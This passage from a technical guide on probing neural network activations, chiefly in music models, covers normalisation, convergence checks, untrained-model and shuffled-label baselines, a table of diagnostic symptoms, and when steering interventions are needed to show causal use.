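Agarwal removed 87 passages that appeared word for word in both the training and test sets of PoolBench. But this check compares exact texts, so it can't match a passage with its rewritten version. Such pairs may explain why some of PoolBench's scores fall below chance.

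### Normalisation and convergence

Some coordinates of an activation vary far more than others. A kernel's distances depend mostly on those coordinates, and a penalty on large weights also makes a probe rely on them more. The usual remedy is to subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Both numbers should come from the training clips alone and be computed after pooling, since averages vary less than single activations.

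Normalisation can also leak the label. *Randomly weighted CNNs for (music) audio classification* (Pons and Serra, 2018) used untrained networks to classify songs by genre. When the networks normalised each batch by its own statistics, accuracy depended on the batch size. It was highest when each batch contained all 100 songs of one genre, probably because every song in a genre then had the same scaling. Without batch normalisation, the batch size made no difference.

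The training loss is a better check of convergence than the test score. Two runs of a linear probe from different starting points should end at the same loss. With seven balanced scales, a loss above 1.95 is worse than giving each scale equal probability, so the fit has failed. A feed-forward probe should fit the training clips at least as well as a linear one, and if it doesn't, its training has gone wrong. These checks matter when comparing readouts because EleutherAI's results show that changing only the optimiser can change which readout scores best.

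### What an untrained model scores

A probe can score well even on an untrained network. Repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and settings, on the same architecture with random weights shows how much of a score comes from training. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report this baseline for SynTheory, but there are several such results for other music models.

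*Unifying Symbolic Music Arrangement* (2024) describes a 12-layer transformer that arranges written music for different instruments. The researchers fitted linear probes to the mean of its output activations to find out what it had learned in pre-training. The accuracies below are percentages. The last column is the untrained model's accuracy above chance divided by the pre-trained model's accuracy above chance.

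| Label | Chance | Untrained | Trained only to arrange | Pre-trained | Share of the lead without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chord root | 8.3 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 62.9 | 74% |
| Chord quality | 11.1 | 38.1 | 39.3 | 50.1 | 69% |
| Instrument | 2.9 | 39.0 | 41.5 | 46.1 | 83% |

Pre-training added 14 points to the untrained model's score on chord roots, a smaller gain than the comparison with chance suggests. Some of the untrained model's score may also come from unbalanced labels. The researchers transposed songs to C major or A minor, which probably makes some roots much more common than others, so always guessing the most common root could beat the chance rate of 8.3 per cent.

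Training helps more on some tasks than others. Pons and Serra averaged the outputs of untrained convolutional networks over each clip and trained a classifier on the averages. On 13 ballroom rhythm classes, the best network reached 89.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 63.3 for hand-made MFCC features and 93.7 for a trained network from another study. On ten genres, the best untrained network reached 59.7 per cent, compared with 82.1 for a trained one. The best network for rhythm had filters that ran along the sound's loudness over time, so its design already suited the task.

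Their genre result also shows that a significance test can leave out an important source of error. They report, based on three runs, that the untrained network's 59.7 per cent accuracy is significantly better than the 53.4 per cent from MFCCs. This test accounts for variation between runs, but not for the sampling error that comes from having only 290 test songs. By the unpaired formula, which includes that error, the lead is only about 1.5 standard errors.

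Random layers help a linear probe because they compute many non-linear combinations of the input. A linear probe on top of them resembles a feed-forward probe whose hidden layer has random weights. In the small digit-recognition network that Alain and Bengio probed, random layers cut the probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent. *A Methodology for Exploring Deep Convolutional Features in Relation to Hand-Crafted Features* (2021) reports that in music audio, untrained features resemble hand-made ones more closely than trained features do.

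A last-token probe can also score above chance on an untrained network. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the language model OLMo 3 32B a prompt with nine sentences and added a vector to the activations of one of them. They then used a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the last token's activation. When the model had random weights, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent expected by chance. With shuffled labels, it scored 11.3 per cent. Attention moves information to later positions even before training, so the last token's activation carried information about which sentence had been altered. After the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, the probe reached 98.3 per cent.

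It is best to try several random initialisations. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that probes on random text encoders averaged 57.8 per cent on a sentiment task but reached 76 per cent at their best. A trained model that scored 70 per cent would look impressive against that average, even though the best random encoder beat it.

You can also randomise only part of a model. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* compares the language model ELMo with a version that keeps its trained word vectors but has random weights above them. This isolates what the upper layers learned. Probes can reach high accuracy even on random models, but the number of bits needed to transmit the labels differs clearly between random and trained models.

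A raw-input baseline shows how well a probe can do without the network's layers. For MusicGen, the input could be the average of the vectors that enter the first layer, along with hand-made features such as chroma. For text, simpler inputs may be enough. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) includes a baseline that uses only properties such as a token's length, its frequency and whether it begins with a space.

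The same study also shuffles labels, but only among tokens that are similar in these properties. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, even if the score with the real labels is far above every shuffled score. Reaching 0.01 takes 99 shuffles. Ordinary shuffling shows what the procedure scores when the activations carry no information about the labels, while a control task shows how much the probe can memorise.

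### From symptom to cause

Several of these checks help explain a suspicious score. The table lists the most likely cause of each symptom and a test to confirm it or rule it out.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe is near chance, but a feed-forward probe succeeds | The label depends on a combination of features, or the linear fit failed | Fit the linear probe from two starting points until the losses agree. If it is still near chance, train it on finer labels, such as root and scale together |
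| The score is well below chance | Related examples with opposite labels are on both sides of the split, or the labels are reversed | Keep related examples together. If the score stays below chance, check the labels |
| The training score is far above the test score | The probe memorises, or the test examples differ in kind | Test on new examples of the same kind as the training set. If the gap remains, use a smaller probe or more data |
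| The last-token score changes when the clip is cut elsewhere | The final activation mostly reflects the sound at that moment | Compare several end points within one beat, and do the same for the mean |
| The mean-pooled score falls as inputs lengthen | Irrelevant tokens dilute the signal, or the threshold no longer fits | Add neutral text around the same passages. If AUROC falls too, try a maximum or a window. If only accuracy falls, reset the threshold |
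| The validation score is far above the test score | The search tried too many layers and settings for the number of validation examples | Repeat the search on a new split and see whether it picks similar settings |
| An untrained model scores almost as well | The input or the architecture already makes the label easy to read | Probe the raw input, then try a harder version of the task |

You can test the effect of the end point without running the model again, because under causal attention the activation at position 190 is the same as if the sequence had ended there. (For MusicGen, this is only approximately true of the audio, because EnCodec is non-causal.) One beat covers 25 positions, so you can train and test a last-token probe at positions 176, 181, 186, 191, 196 and 200. If the scores vary widely, the published figure depends partly on where the clips end.

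Long documents may cover different topics from short ones, so a score that falls as inputs get longer doesn't prove dilution. Adding neutral text to the same passages helps separate length from content, because it changes the length without changing the evidence.

### When a causal test is needed

A probe that can read a concept is enough for monitoring, but showing that the model uses the concept, or that the probe's direction can steer the model, requires an intervention.

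A concept that a probe reads more accurately can be harder to steer. Zhao and colleagues' probe reads scales more accurately than notes, but their steering worked far better for notes. Steering reached 0.176 on scales, which is about four standard errors above chance with 1,750 clips, so it probably had some effect. But naming the scale in the text prompt did slightly better, at 0.190. For notes, steering reached 0.824, while the prompt reached only 0.436.

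A useful intervention tests the concept's direction against a random direction of the same length, at several strengths and layers. If both change the output equally, the effect comes from disturbing the model rather than from the concept. The test should also measure the effect on unrelated concepts and overall quality, preferably with something other than the probe that supplied the direction. Koo and colleagues checked their instrument steering with both listeners and objective measures.

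A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the layer or the strength may have been wrong. Rubin and colleagues asked OLMo which sentence they had altered. After 8.4 billion training tokens, when the probe was already almost perfect, the model still answered at chance. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time when they added the vector at layer 0, but only 37.7 per cent of the time when they added it at layer 6. Even the higher figure doesn't show that the model's answer relies on the features the probe reads. To test that, one could remove the probe's directions from the last token's activation and check whether accuracy falls more than it does when the same number of random directions are removed.
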